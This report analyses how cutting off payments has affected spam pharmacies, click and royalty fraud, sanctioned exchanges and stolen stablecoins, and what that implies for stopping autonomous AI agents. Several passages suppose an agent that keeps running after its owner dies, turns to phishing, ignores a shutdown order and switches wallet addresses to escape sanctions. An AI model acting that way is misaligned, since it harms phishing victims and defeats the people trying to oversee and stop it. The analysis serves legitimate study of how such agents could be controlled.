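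Something close to this happened in 2010, when an Icelandic bank closed the accounts that RX-Promotion used for controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers, after Visa complained in May. These drugs brought in 48 per cent of the programme's revenue when it could take cards for them. It did not restore those payments until August, and it made a loss in at least one month. Fines and higher average commissions also hurt its finances.

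Language models would give a programme like this a little more protection against lost sales. Customer service and administration took 4.1 per cent of its revenue. If models had done all that work for free, the programme could have lost 70 per cent of its sales before its profit disappeared, instead of 56 per cent.

### What happened to spam afterwards

Spam was falling when these studies appeared, but payment controls were only one possible cause. Krebs on Security's *PharmaLeaks* (June 2012) reported that spam's share of email had recently reached historic lows, though it had been rising again since April, according to the security company Symantec. SpamIt's orders had begun to decline in mid-2009, two years before Visa's new rules.

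Technical action against spammers could also have large effects. Worldwide email traffic fell by a third when one big spammer went offline in 2009, according to the blog post *The Economics of Spam* (2012). The post summarises Rao and Reiley's article of the same name and was written by an editor of the journal that published the article. The evidence on payment controls is stronger for their effects on particular sellers than for their effect on the total amount of spam.

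Google (2015) later listed the disruption of payments for illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software among its academic partners' successes. Google had supported some of this research, so its praise is not independent. It also reported that it had taken a similar economic approach to protecting its own service and had raised the black-market price of bulk Google accounts by 30 to 40 per cent.

The crackdown on cards may have pushed criminals into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but none of these studies followed the same people from spam into ransomware. The timing fits, since ransomware demanding Bitcoin spread widely after 2012. Botnet owners could also put their hijacked machines to other uses, and the leaked records show advertisers moving easily between pharmacy programmes. However, Bitcoin was also becoming easier to buy, which would have helped extortionists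 even if Visa had done nothing.

Bitcoin suited extortion better than illegal software sales partly because a company locked out of its files had a strong reason to learn how to buy it, while someone looking for cheap software could leave a shop that didn't take cards. Payment controls could therefore have closed software shops without affecting extortion, whether or not the same criminals ran both.

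### What carries over to AI agents

The method depended on several conditions, and AI agents meet only some of them:

| Condition | Agent that sells by card | Agent that sells through x402 |
|---|---|---|
| A test purchase shows where the money goes | Yes, to an acquiring bank | Yes, to a blockchain address |
| The sale itself breaks a rule | Only if the product is unlawful or fraudulent | Only if the product is unlawful or fraudulent |
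| Someone has standing to complain | Brand owners, and customers who dispute a charge | Nobody with a comparable route to a freeze |
| Few firms will handle the payments | Not if the business looks ordinary | Few coins are in common use, but the agent needs no bank |
| Replacing the account is slow | Usually | No |

Test purchases should work at least as well against agents. An investigator could buy the developer's $20 subscription and have the card issuer identify the acquiring bank. On x402, the investigator wouldn't even need to buy anything, because the price list includes the receiving address. Investigators could also have agents make the purchases, and sellers could use language models to question new customers, a job that once required telephone staff. But the questions would still put customers off, especially those buying a one-cent lookup.

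Investigators would often find it harder to show that the seller had done something wrong. With counterfeit software, the purchase provided the evidence. But if the developer's agent had begun phishing or ignored an order to shut down, an investigator who bought a subscription would still receive accurate summaries of procurement notices. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as from the phishing victims, the model provider or the server host.

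Someone must also have enough at stake to pursue a complaint. A software maker could see its own products on sale and had staff to make test purchases, whereas millions of spam recipients each lose only a few minutes. People who receive an agent's unwanted emails are in the same position as those recipients.

Few banks were willing to serve the pharmacies and pirates because of their reputation. A business that sells procurement summaries could apply to almost any acquiring bank. Card networks could create a similar shortage of willing banks by classing all businesses run by agents as high-risk, but honest operators would then pay higher fees. In McCoy and colleagues' account, high-risk sellers could pay 10 per cent plus up to $2 per sale. On the $20 subscription, that would be up to $4, compared with about $1.09 at PayPal's ordinary rate.

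Customers' dependence on cards may be the condition that changes most with AI agents. The software pirates failed with Bitcoin because their customers were used to cards, but an agent that sells to other agents may have customers who already hold stablecoins. An operator whose merchant account closed could keep those customers by moving them to x402, but would need another acquiring bank to approve the business before selling to card users again.

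## Advertising and royalty fraud: measuring exclusion from payouts

To cut off a pirate shop, software makers first had to buy something from it to find its bank. An advertising network already knows which publisher it is about to pay, and can withhold the money if the clicks were fake. Music services are in a similar position with royalties. The record of both businesses shows how well exclusion from payouts works against automated fraud.

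### How a fake click earns money

*Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) describes how search advertising pays publishers. The advertiser pays for each click, and the search engine that supplied the advertisement typically gives 70 per cent to the publisher whose site displayed it and keeps the rest. On a 50-cent click the publisher gets 35 cents, whether or not the visitor buys anything.

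A bot's clicks on a website make money for the site's owner, so fraudsters need sites of their own, as HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* (2026) explains. HUMAN, which sells fraud detection to the advertising industry, calls these cash-out sites. A fraudster fills a site with cheap content, signs it up for advertising and sends bots to it. The bots often run on hijacked computers and phones, because traffic from a home internet connection looks like it comes from an ordinary reader.

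Middlemen make the money hard to follow. A publisher can pass a search engine's advertisements to smaller publishers, which may pass them on again, and each keeps a share. Pearce and colleagues found chains of up to 13 web domains. The search engine pays only the first publisher in the chain and may never learn that the last one exists. A middleman can also mix fake clicks with clicks from honest sites so the total looks normal.

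### Detection, holds and refunds

The advertising industry uses the term "invalid traffic" for clicks and views that don't come from a genuinely interested person. Networks look for patterns that people rarely produce, such as one address clicking far too often or many publishers sharing the same odd group of visitors. Some also show "bluff" advertisements, which are so irrelevant that few people would click on them.

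A network can also pay less for a publisher's clicks without deciding which ones are fake, a practice called smart-pricing. Suppose two sites each send an advertiser 100 real visitors, of whom ten buy something, and the second site adds 100 fake clicks. If the advertiser pays $1 a click and the site receives 70 cents of that, the honest site earns $70. The second site's clicks lead to a purchase half as often, so the network halves their price, and the site's 200 clicks also earn $70. Real systems use more signals than this and are less exact.

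If the network finds fake clicks before it bills the advertiser, nobody pays for them. If it finds them later but before it pays the publisher, it can deduct the earnings from the publisher's balance and refund the advertiser. Google's AdSense pays between the 21st and the 26th of the month after the publisher earns the money. A ban on the 20th can therefore cost a publisher about 50 days of income, while a ban just after a payment costs about three weeks. As in the break-even model, a longer delay before payment makes each ban more expensive for a cheating publisher.

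AdSense also pays nothing until a US publisher's balance reaches $100. An average iLands agent costs 23 cents a day to run. If it earned that much from advertisements, it would take 435 days to reach the minimum, and it would need about $100 from elsewhere to cover its running costs until then.

Networks have mixed incentives to look for fraud. On $100 of fake clicks, a network with a 30 per cent share makes $30, which it gives up if it refunds the advertiser. Every middleman also gains, and Pearce and colleagues suspect that many of them are complicit. But advertisers who track their sales will bid less for clicks that produce none, and may leave. That pressure is probably weaker for television and video advertising, where advertisers rarely expect viewers to buy immediately.

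### ZeroAccess and what happened when its orders stopped

ZeroAccess was a botnet of an estimated 1.9 million infected computers in August 2013. It committed click fraud with two programs. One opened a hidden browser window and clicked on advertisements. The other waited for the computer's owner to search the web and click on an ordinary result, then sent them to an advertiser's site instead. The second method was much harder to detect because the visitor was a real person who might even buy something.

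On 5 December 2013, Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that controlled both programs. Pearce and colleagues used a large advertising network's click records from the days before and after to look for traffic sellers whose clicks collapsed within the hour and, in some cases, recovered when the botnet's operators sent out replacement software. Honest sellers can also lose traffic suddenly, for instance when an advertiser's budget runs out, so the researchers checked how many of each seller's clicks came from parts of the internet with infected computers. They then reviewed about 2,000 suspicious sellers by hand and could confidently link only 54 of them to the botnet.

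Those 54 sellers supplied more than 100,000 clicks a day. Pearce and colleagues doubled the figure to allow for sellers they could not be sure about, then multiplied it by five to allow for other advertising networks, which gives about a million fake clicks a day. At 10 cents each, the low end of what advertisers were paying, the loss was around $100,000 a day. The estimate is rough. It includes the shares taken by the network and the middlemen, and nobody could tell how much reached the botnet's owners.

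Smart-pricing had reduced the damage before anyone identified the 54 sellers. Their clicks led to purchases less often than those of similar sellers, in some cases only a third as often, so the network was already discounting them. The clicks that came from real people had not produced enough sales to avoid the discount. But the sellers were still being paid, and the 10 cents was the price after the discount, so smart-pricing made the fraud less profitable without ending it.

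The seizure had a larger but temporary effect. Within hours the operators restored part of the fraud, but the next day they stopped it all and distributed software containing the words "WHITE FLAG". Pearce and colleagues do not know why. The operators resumed in March 2014 without the search hijacking. Researchers at the security company SecureWorks saw the botnet become inactive that July and return about six months later, no larger than before, according to a report republished by Vulners.

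Expelling the sellers would also have had limits. Pearce and colleagues point out that a little-known publisher has no reputation to lose and may be able to rejoin the same network through a different middleman.

### Methbot and 3ve: recovering money after it has gone

Two American prosecutions give figures that are firmer because they are based on what victims paid. The first concerned Methbot, a scheme in which Aleksandr Zhukov ran a company that posed as an advertising network. Other networks paid the company to place video advertisements on websites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, he instead rented more than 2,000 servers and programmed them to load the advertisements on blank pages while imitating people browsing at home. He falsely labelled the pages as belonging to more than 6,000 real publishers, including The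 New York Times.

The second scheme, 3ve, was larger. Google helped investigate it and found that it had three operations and controlled over a million internet addresses at its peak. The criminal case concerned one of these operations, which used hidden browsers on infected computers to load advertisements on fabricated pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* reports the losses and what happened to the defendants.

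| | Methbot | 3ve (the operation in the criminal case) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2014 to December 2016 | December 2015 to October 2018 |
| Machines | Over 2,000 rented servers | Over 1.7 million infected computers |
| Publishers impersonated | Over 6,000 | Over 86,000 web domains |
| Paid for unseen advertisements | Over $7 million | Over $29 million |
| Forfeiture | $3.8 million ordered | $15.1 million recovered |
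| Defendants | Zhukov sentenced to ten years | Two pleaded guilty, one still at large in 2022 |

Early estimates of such schemes can be far too high. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* puts Methbot's sales at $3 million to $5 million a day. At that rate, the scheme would have taken about two days to collect the $7 million that the court case covers. Any victims left out of the case could hardly explain a difference of several hundred times.

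The United States recovered about half of what 3ve's victims paid, an unusually good result. The recovery required arrests in Malaysia and Estonia, two extraditions and help from the Swiss authorities, and the money arrived more than three years after the first arrest. An ad network that had noticed the fraud before the payout was due could have withheld the same money without a court order.

### What ads.txt stopped

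Methbot and 3ve could impersonate publishers because buyers had no easy way to check who was entitled to sell a publisher's advertising space. In 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, which sets standards for online advertising, introduced ads.txt, a file that a publisher posts on its own website to list the companies and account numbers allowed to sell its space. If a bot's operator offers space on a page that supposedly belongs to the publisher, the buyer can check whether the seller's account is on the list and decline to bid if it isn't.

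Bashir, Arshad and colleagues (2019) followed the standard for 15 months in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*. More than 60 per cent of the popular publishers that sold space by automated auction had adopted it, and buyers generally seemed to respect it. But the researchers found major exchanges buying space from unauthorised sellers, and many ads.txt files contained errors.

Long lists were another weakness, because many publishers authorise dozens of resellers and do not check what each one sells. In 2020 the measurement company Integral Ad Science described 404bot, a scheme that invented pages on real publishers' sites and sold ad space on them through resellers on the publishers' lists. The company estimated the losses at $15 million or more.

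The standard also does nothing about fake readers. Someone who owns a cash-out site can post an accurate ads.txt file for it. Ads.txt therefore gives fraudsters a reason to own websites instead of impersonating them, and most of the large schemes that HUMAN has described since 2025 use sites of their own. Impersonation continues, though. In July, HUMAN Security (2026) reported that a group of sellers had passed off invalid traffic as premium television ad space, each offering up to nearly two billion slots a day.

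### Apps, television boxes and shared cash-out sites

HUMAN Security's *HUMAN Disrupts Sophisticated Mobile App Fraud Scheme SlopAds* (2025) describes SlopAds, a typical recent scheme that used 224 apps in Google's app store. Once installed, the apps opened hidden browser windows, visited cash-out sites and clicked on the advertisements there. People downloaded the apps more than 38 million times before Google removed them.

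The operators had advertised their own apps to attract those downloads. A later scheme called Trapdoor worked in a similar way, and HUMAN Security's *HUMAN’s Satori Researchers Identify and Disrupt Multi-Layered Ad Fraud and Malvertising Scheme* calls it a "self-funding pipeline". Money from fake clicks can pay for the advertisements that bring in the next group of phones. A self-funding agent that spends its surplus on copies of itself would grow in the same way. In both cases, a payer that withholds the income also slows the growth.

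Low5, which HUMAN reported in March 2026, was a network of more than 3,000 cash-out sites shared by several groups of fraudsters. Most of the sites offered simple games copied from other publishers, and all of them were built from a few dozen templates. After Google removed 63 apps that had been sending traffic to the sites, other fraudsters could still use them. HUMAN also found that some devices in BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of cheap Android devices, were earning money through the sites.

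The sites and the accounts behind them are therefore better targets than the apps for a network that wants to stop payouts. The number of accounts matters more than the number of sites. If 3,000 sites pay into 30 accounts, banning one account cuts off the income from about 100 sites. If each site has its own account, the operator can replace a banned account by buying a new domain name and applying again.

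BADBOX shows how a botnet can recover. The first version infected 74,000 devices. HUMAN Security put the number infected by its successor at more than a million. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), which announced a lawsuit against the operators, put it at more than ten million. In November 2026, HUMAN announced that it had disrupted a third version, which its *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* calls the largest advertising fraud ever disclosed.

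| Scheme | Reported | Peak bid requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| SlopAds | September 2025 | 2.3 billion |
| Low5 | March 2026 | About 2 billion |
| Trapdoor | 2026 | 480 million |
| BADBOX 3.0 | November 2026 | About 40 billion |

The number of bid requests, like the number of x402 payments, is a poor guide to income. A bid request only offers ad space for sale. Many requests attract no buyer, and detection companies filter out others before the auction. HUMAN's announcements of SlopAds and Low5 give no revenue figures, and the company has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers.

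The security news site ThreatRoundup (2026) reports that BADBOX 3.0, at its peak, accounted for more than 4 per cent of the internet television traffic HUMAN saw. It also enrolled infected devices in 11 networks that rent out people's home internet connections. Udinmwen (2026), in *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests*, notes that some of the devices arrive already infected. An operator with income from renting out connections could keep the botnet going even if every advertising network refused to pay.

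### Machine-made articles and videos

AI has made the content of cash-out sites much cheaper to produce. In July, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the security company Bitsight had found a brand of Android television box clicking on advertisements at websites run by the group that coordinated the fraud. The sites were full of machine-written articles on finance, health, games and food. They showed advertisements only to visitors that matched the boxes' profile, so an inspector using an ordinary computer would have seen none.

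The payouts went to shell companies in Hong Kong and Singapore and to one-person businesses. An advertising network that checked the documents would have found a legal owner for each account. Bitsight had to study the apps and the websites to connect them to one company in mainland China.

Other AI content farms attract real readers through search engines and social media. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found 49 news sites written mostly by AI in May 2023 and had counted 1,271 by May 2025. The number has probably risen considerably since then. In June 2023, NewsGuard found advertisements for 141 well-known brands on such sites, and Google had supplied more than 90 per cent of the advertisements. Most of the brands had bid for a type of reader, and an automated auction had placed their advertisements on these sites without the brands choosing them.

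Tests for invalid traffic do not help against a content farm with real readers. The ad network has to judge the articles instead, which is harder and more open to dispute. Bot clicks are worthless to every advertiser, but someone reading a dull AI-written recipe may buy the saucepan advertised beside it.

YouTube faces the same difficulty with videos. In July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that mass-produced videos do not qualify for a share of advertising revenue. Videos made with AI can still earn money if they add something original.

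In November 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing examined 15,000 of the world's most popular channels and classed 278 as consisting entirely of low-quality AI videos. It estimated their combined income at $117 million a year based on view counts, but could not tell whether YouTube was paying each channel. In January 2026 it found that 16 of the 100 largest AI channels had disappeared or lost their videos. YouTube removes channels for various reasons, however, and little can be inferred from these removals about how many more channels stayed online but stopped earning.

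### Michael Smith's songs

Royalty fraud works like click fraud, with plays in place of clicks. A streaming service generally sets aside a share of its revenue for royalties and divides it according to each song's number of plays. Fake plays take money from other musicians, who cannot inspect the listening records, and don't increase the total the service pays. The service therefore has less to lose directly than the musicians it would be protecting.

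Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, exploited this from 2017 to 2024. In a plan that prosecutors later quoted, he calculated that 1,040 accounts playing 636 songs a day would produce 661,440 plays and, at half a cent each, earn about $3,300 a day. AI Musicpreneur also gives 1,040 as the number of accounts, but according to *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026), Smith later had as many as 10,000 at a time.

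He needed AI because a streaming service would notice one song getting hundreds of thousands of plays a day from the same accounts. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he generated hundreds of thousands of songs to avoid this. Across 100,000 songs, the plays in his original plan would have averaged fewer than seven a day per song. His accounts produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). At half a cent each, those plays would have earned about $400,000.

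Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) recounts that a music distributor flagged Smith's plays as abuse in March 2018 and warned him that October that it would remove his releases. He denied wrongdoing, and the streaming services went on paying him for years. The Mechanical Licensing Collective helped to uncover the fraud, iMusician reports. It collects one type of royalty for songwriters from all the main American services, so it had a fuller view of the plays than any single distributor or service.

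Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*). On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026).

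If the first warning had ended Smith's payments everywhere, he would have lost most of that income without a trial. He could keep going because the payers did not act together. An agent would benefit from the same lack of coordination, and it could do much of Smith's work, including generating songs, registering them and answering a distributor's complaints. But it would still need someone's name and bank account to collect royalties in the usual way.

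### Deezer's exclusion of fake plays

The French streaming service Deezer said it was receiving about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2026, or 39 per cent of all new uploads. It judged that up to 85 per cent of plays of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent of plays across its whole catalogue.

Deezer excludes fraudulent plays from royalties. It also labels AI-generated tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, but it does not withhold royalties from a track just because AI made it. If its detection is accurate, Deezer might pay for only 15 of a track's 100 plays. That could easily turn a profit into a loss for someone who pays to run thousands of listening accounts, while a musician who uses AI and has real listeners keeps nearly all of the income.

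The figures come from Deezer and exclude any fake plays it failed to detect. They also do not show what the uploaders did next. Someone whose plays earn nothing on Deezer can use the same tracks and bots on a larger service with weaker checks.

### After the payments stop

Researchers do not seem to have tracked a large group of excluded websites or channels to count how many closed. The nearest evidence is a study of other ways to earn money on YouTube, *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (Hua, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022). They looked for links to donation pages, merchandise, affiliate offers and similar sources of income on popular channels. They found such links in 18 per cent of videos and on 61 per cent of channels.

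Channels with far-right or anti-feminist content used these sources more often, and in greater variety, than comparable channels. Hua and colleagues concluded that excluding such channels from advertising may not be very effective. Their comparison doesn't show that exclusion pushed channels towards donations, since political channels may ask supporters for money anyway. It also doesn't show whether donations replaced all of the lost advertising income.

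These channels had loyal viewers who could donate or buy merchandise. A cash-out site's audience is bots, so its owner can only look for another network that will pay for the same traffic, or put the hijacked devices to another use, as BADBOX's operators did. Exclusion should therefore hurt an earner with a fake audience more than one with a real audience, as long as the other networks refuse it too. An AI content farm is somewhere in between, because its readers are real but most of them arrive from a search and would hardly notice if the site closed.

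An AI agent with a following could move to donations more easily than a content farm. Truth Terminal attracted large gifts, while the iLands agents, which had no such following, seem to have received very little from the strangers they emailed.

### Agents that platforms pay

A payer that holds the money needs less proof than a court, because its contract with the publisher usually lets it withhold payment for traffic it considers invalid. This makes exclusion quick but leaves an honest publisher with little recourse after a mistaken ban.

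The tests may become less useful as more people send agents to browse and shop for them. Until recently, a network could treat nearly all automated visits as worthless. If a person's shopping agent reads an advertisement and buys the product, the advertiser has gained a sale from an automated visit. Networks will have to separate agents that act for a customer from bots that imitate one, and smart-pricing may work better for this than bot detection because it depends on sales. A fraudster could respond by having agents make small purchases, but would have to pay for them.

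If an advertising network banned the developer's agent described earlier, the agent would lose the revenue from its free website but keep the income from its $20 subscriptions and one-cent lookups. The network might have no grounds for a ban, because the website's readers could be real even if the agent had turned to phishing elsewhere.

The network would have more influence if advertising were the agent's only income. If the developer died and his bank closed the account that receives the payouts, the next payout would fail, even if the network had never suspected the agent of anything.

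## Sanctions and frozen stablecoins: what enforcement records show

Michael Smith kept collecting royalties for years after the first warning because each streaming service decided for itself whether to pay him. Financial sanctions remove that choice, because every firm under a government's authority has to stop dealing with anyone the government lists. The United States has listed software as well as people, and stablecoin issuers have frozen billions of dollars in stolen coins, so there is already a record of how such measures work on money that no bank holds.

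### How a listing works

In the United States, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main sanctions list. An entry gives a name, known aliases and other identifying details, which since 2018 have included cryptocurrency addresses. A US firm that holds property belonging to someone on the list must block it, which means the owner keeps title but cannot use or move it. The firm must also report the property to OFAC within ten business days.

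Dealing with a listed person, even unknowingly, can lead to a fine. In 2025 the maximum for each violation was about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was larger. Deliberate violations can also lead to prison. In theory, a company that sold a one-cent lookup to a listed address could be fined about $378,000, although OFAC would be very unlikely to impose a fine that large.

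Most of these duties apply only to Americans and to business in the United States, but OFAC can threaten foreign firms with secondary sanctions. A foreign bank that does significant business with a listed person may lose its accounts at American banks, which it needs for dollar payments. Some foreign firms also cut ties voluntarily. The Defiant's *NY Fed Report Shows Mixed Impact of Tornado Cash Sanctions* mentions that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX decided to block accounts that dealt with Garantex, a listed Russian exchange.

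### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hides where coins came from. Suppose 1,000 people each deposit one ether into the same contract. Each can later withdraw one ether to a new address by proving that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. An observer who sees a withdrawal has a one-in-1,000 chance of guessing its source. With fewer depositors, the source is easier to guess, and a single depositor would have no privacy.

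Tornado Cash's developers gave up the power to change its main contracts in 2020, and since then nobody has been able to alter them or switch them off. OFAC listed Tornado Cash anyway on 8 August 2022, stating that it had been used to launder more than $7 billion. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes this as the first listing of a smart contract that works without anyone holding the users' funds.

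The contracts kept working, but people used them much less. Brownworth and colleagues found that average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 before the listing to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The token that gives holders votes on the project lost 60 per cent of its value within days. Other shocks also hit Tornado Cash. The main websites for using it went offline, some exchanges began blocking coins that had passed through it, and Dutch police arrested one of its developers two days after the listing.

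People who knew how to send commands directly to the contracts could still use them. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that 487 addresses deposited about $62.6 million in the first eight weeks after the listing, and that only 75 of them had made a deposit before it. The others may also have belonged to existing users, since anyone can create a new address and existing users had an obvious reason to do so.

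The amount of money in the contracts recovered better than the number of transactions. Brownworth and colleagues found that, after heavy initial withdrawals, average holdings rose above their earlier level in every pool except the one for deposits of 100 ether. That comparison probably overstates the recovery, because the earlier average goes back to January 2020, when the pools were new. Fewer new addresses also joined, which made it easier to guess who had made a withdrawal.

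*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracks activity on Tornado Cash across three blockchains until June 2025. Activity stayed low throughout, even after the United States lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Tornado Cash depends on having many users and becomes less useful as people leave, so former users may have had little reason to return.

### Who kept processing the transactions

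When a user submits a transaction on Ethereum, a specialist called a builder puts it into a block with others. A proposer, chosen at random for each block, picks whichever builder's block pays the most, usually without seeing what is in it. About 7,500 computers then add the block to their copies of the record.

Brownworth and colleagues found that compliance with the Tornado Cash sanctions weakened at each step away from the user. Users reacted most, then builders, then proposers. The computers that keep the blockchain's record do not seem to have rejected any blocks for containing Tornado Cash transactions. The share of blocks containing these transactions generally rose after the listing. Earlier research found that the sanctions delayed them by only seconds.

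Block builders who refuse Tornado Cash transactions only delay them unless every builder refuses. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if nine in ten blocks come from builders who refuse, a user still waits only about two minutes on average for a builder who will include the transaction.

Still, Ethereum's block builders came closer to refusing Tornado Cash transactions entirely than the network's design would suggest. Twelve builders made about 79 per cent of blocks. After a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions, and two that continued then made over half the blocks containing them. The builders that continued do not seem to have done so for money, since blocks with these transactions paid lower fees than others. Brownworth and colleagues attribute their behaviour to principle, and partly to doubt about whether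 the sanctions were lawful.

Refusals by x402 facilitators are easy to get round for the same reason, whereas each stablecoin has only one issuer.

### The courts and the developers

Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury a month after the listing. They lost in a Texas district court in August 2023 but won on appeal in November 2024. The emergency powers law behind the listing covers only property, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could control them or stop others from using them. The judges did not dispute that criminals had used Tornado Cash, but they left it to Congress to change the law.

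The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list on 21 March 2025, after more than two and a half years of sanctions. The following month, the Texas court barred the Treasury from relisting the contracts.

Enforcement has affected Tornado Cash's developers more than the software itself. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He appealed, and the court released him under electronic monitoring in early 2025. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Prosecutors asked in March 2026 to retry him on those two charges. A third developer, Roman Semenov, was still at large when Storm stood trial.

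### An agent that nobody owns

Suppose the developer of the procurement-summary agent dies, and the agent keeps running and turns to phishing. The Tornado Cash appeal ruling would probably give the agent little protection, even though it too is now software that no living person directs. Whoever holds the key to the agent's wallet can spend the coins and stop anyone else from spending them, so the coins look much more like ordinary property than the Tornado Cash contracts did. The coins may belong to the developer's heirs, and the server belongs to the hosting company.

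It would be harder to show that a foreign person has an interest in the coins, as the sanctions law requires. If the developer and the heirs are American, OFAC may not be able to list the wallet. Prosecutors could still ask a court to forfeit the proceeds of the phishing. The government brings a US civil forfeiture case against the property itself, so it does not first have to find an owner. Anyone with a claim to the property can come forward.

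Tornado Cash also differs from an agent in having no running costs, because its users pay the blockchain's fees for each transaction. Cutting off its income could therefore never have stopped it, whereas an agent has to keep buying server time and model calls from companies that can refuse its money. However, a list of agents' addresses would go out of date much faster than a list of Tornado Cash contracts, which stay at the same addresses permanently, because an agent can create a new address whenever OFAC lists the old one.

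An agent whose keys are in sealed hardware would be more like Tornado Cash, because no person could spend its coins or hand them over, although the agent still could.

### Garantex and its successor

Garantex let customers swap roubles for cryptocurrency. After OFAC listed it in April 2022, it kept operating for almost three years, often changing its wallet addresses so that other exchanges would not recognise its payments. US prosecutors put its total transactions since April 2019 at $96 billion or more, and the tracing company Elliptic estimated that over $60 billion of that came after the listing. Together, these estimates imply that its average monthly transactions rose from about $1 billion before the listing to about $1.7 billion afterwards.

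Garantex might have grown even faster without the listing. Visa and Mastercard had suspended their Russian business in March 2022, and Western governments had cut several Russian banks off from international payment messaging, so many Russians had a new reason to use an exchange like Garantex.

On 6 March 2025 Tether, the company behind the stablecoin USDT, froze about $28 million in wallets belonging to the exchange Garantex. Garantex stopped trading and withdrawals the same day. The frozen coins equalled only about half a day's business at its earlier rate, but an exchange needs coins on hand to pay its customers, and Garantex could not know which of its wallets Tether would freeze next. American, German and Finnish authorities also seized its servers and web addresses that week, and prosecutors charged two of its administrators, so we cannot tell whether the freeze alone would have closed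 the exchange.

Within about two weeks, a replacement called Grinex was attracting Garantex's customers. Its owners had registered the company in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, before the seizures, which suggests they had prepared for them. Customers recovered some of their balances in A7A5, a rouble stablecoin whose issuer was unlikely to obey an American order. When OFAC sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, it said the exchange had already handled billions of dollars.

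The blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis later estimated that more than $93 billion in A7A5 had changed hands in less than a year. Like x402 payment counts, this figure can include the same money many times, so it does not show that A7A5 replaced all of Garantex's business. But the United States evidently still considered the network behind the coin important in October 2026, when the Treasury imposed new sanctions on A7 and described it as a shadow banking network that Iran uses (The Insider, *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network*, 2026). The new measures could also bar American banks from transfers involving A7's foreign shell companies (Meduza, *U.S. designates Russia-linked sanctions-evasion payment network A7*, 2026).

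Garantex had staff, loyal customers and months to prepare, and it operated from a country whose government had no wish to close it. A single agent would have none of these advantages. It could open an account at an exchange like Grinex, if the exchange allowed it, but A7A5 would be of little use unless the agent's model provider or host accepted the coin. If the agent had to sell A7A5 for something its suppliers accepted, it would again depend on an exchange.

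### How much of a theft issuers can freeze

The largest test of stablecoin freezes began on 29 October 2026, when North Korean hackers stole about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it within 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports, citing TRM Labs figures, that Tether froze $971 million in USDT 37 minutes after the main theft. Circle froze $823 million in USDC three minutes later.

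| Time after the theft | Total frozen | Share of the stolen money |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | $1.8 billion | 28% |
| One day | About $2.3 billion | 36% |
| One week | About $2.8 billion | 44% |
| 25 days | Over $2.9 billion | 46% |

The later figures come from Daodu's *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (2026), Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), which cites Elliptic, and the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). They do not all count the same things, and the Justice Department's figure includes money already returned. AP's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) gave a slightly lower total, $2.7 billion, two weeks after the theft. Still, the figures show fairly clearly that on the first day, issuers and exchanges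 froze most of the money they would ever catch.

Speed was only part of the reason. In February 2025 the same group stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, and only about 3 per cent was recovered, according to Basis Desk. Within five days, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the hackers had converted some of the money to bitcoin and spread it over thousands of addresses. But nearly everything stolen from Bybit was ether, which has no issuer, so Tether and Circle would have had little to freeze however fast they acted. Two days after the Binance theft, the hackers still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin. Officials and companies caught nearly three-quarters of the rest.

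Some of the hackers' ether could be seized without their keys. Arbitrum is a secondary network that runs on top of Ethereum, and a 12-person council can change its software in an emergency. Nine members agreed to move 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of the network's own tokens out of the hackers' control. At 5 November prices, the coins were worth about $30 million. Basis Desk reports that the software of 79 of 83 such networks can be changed without giving users time to withdraw. Base, which carries most x402 payments, is also a secondary network on Ethereum, so ether that an agent held there might not be safe from seizure.

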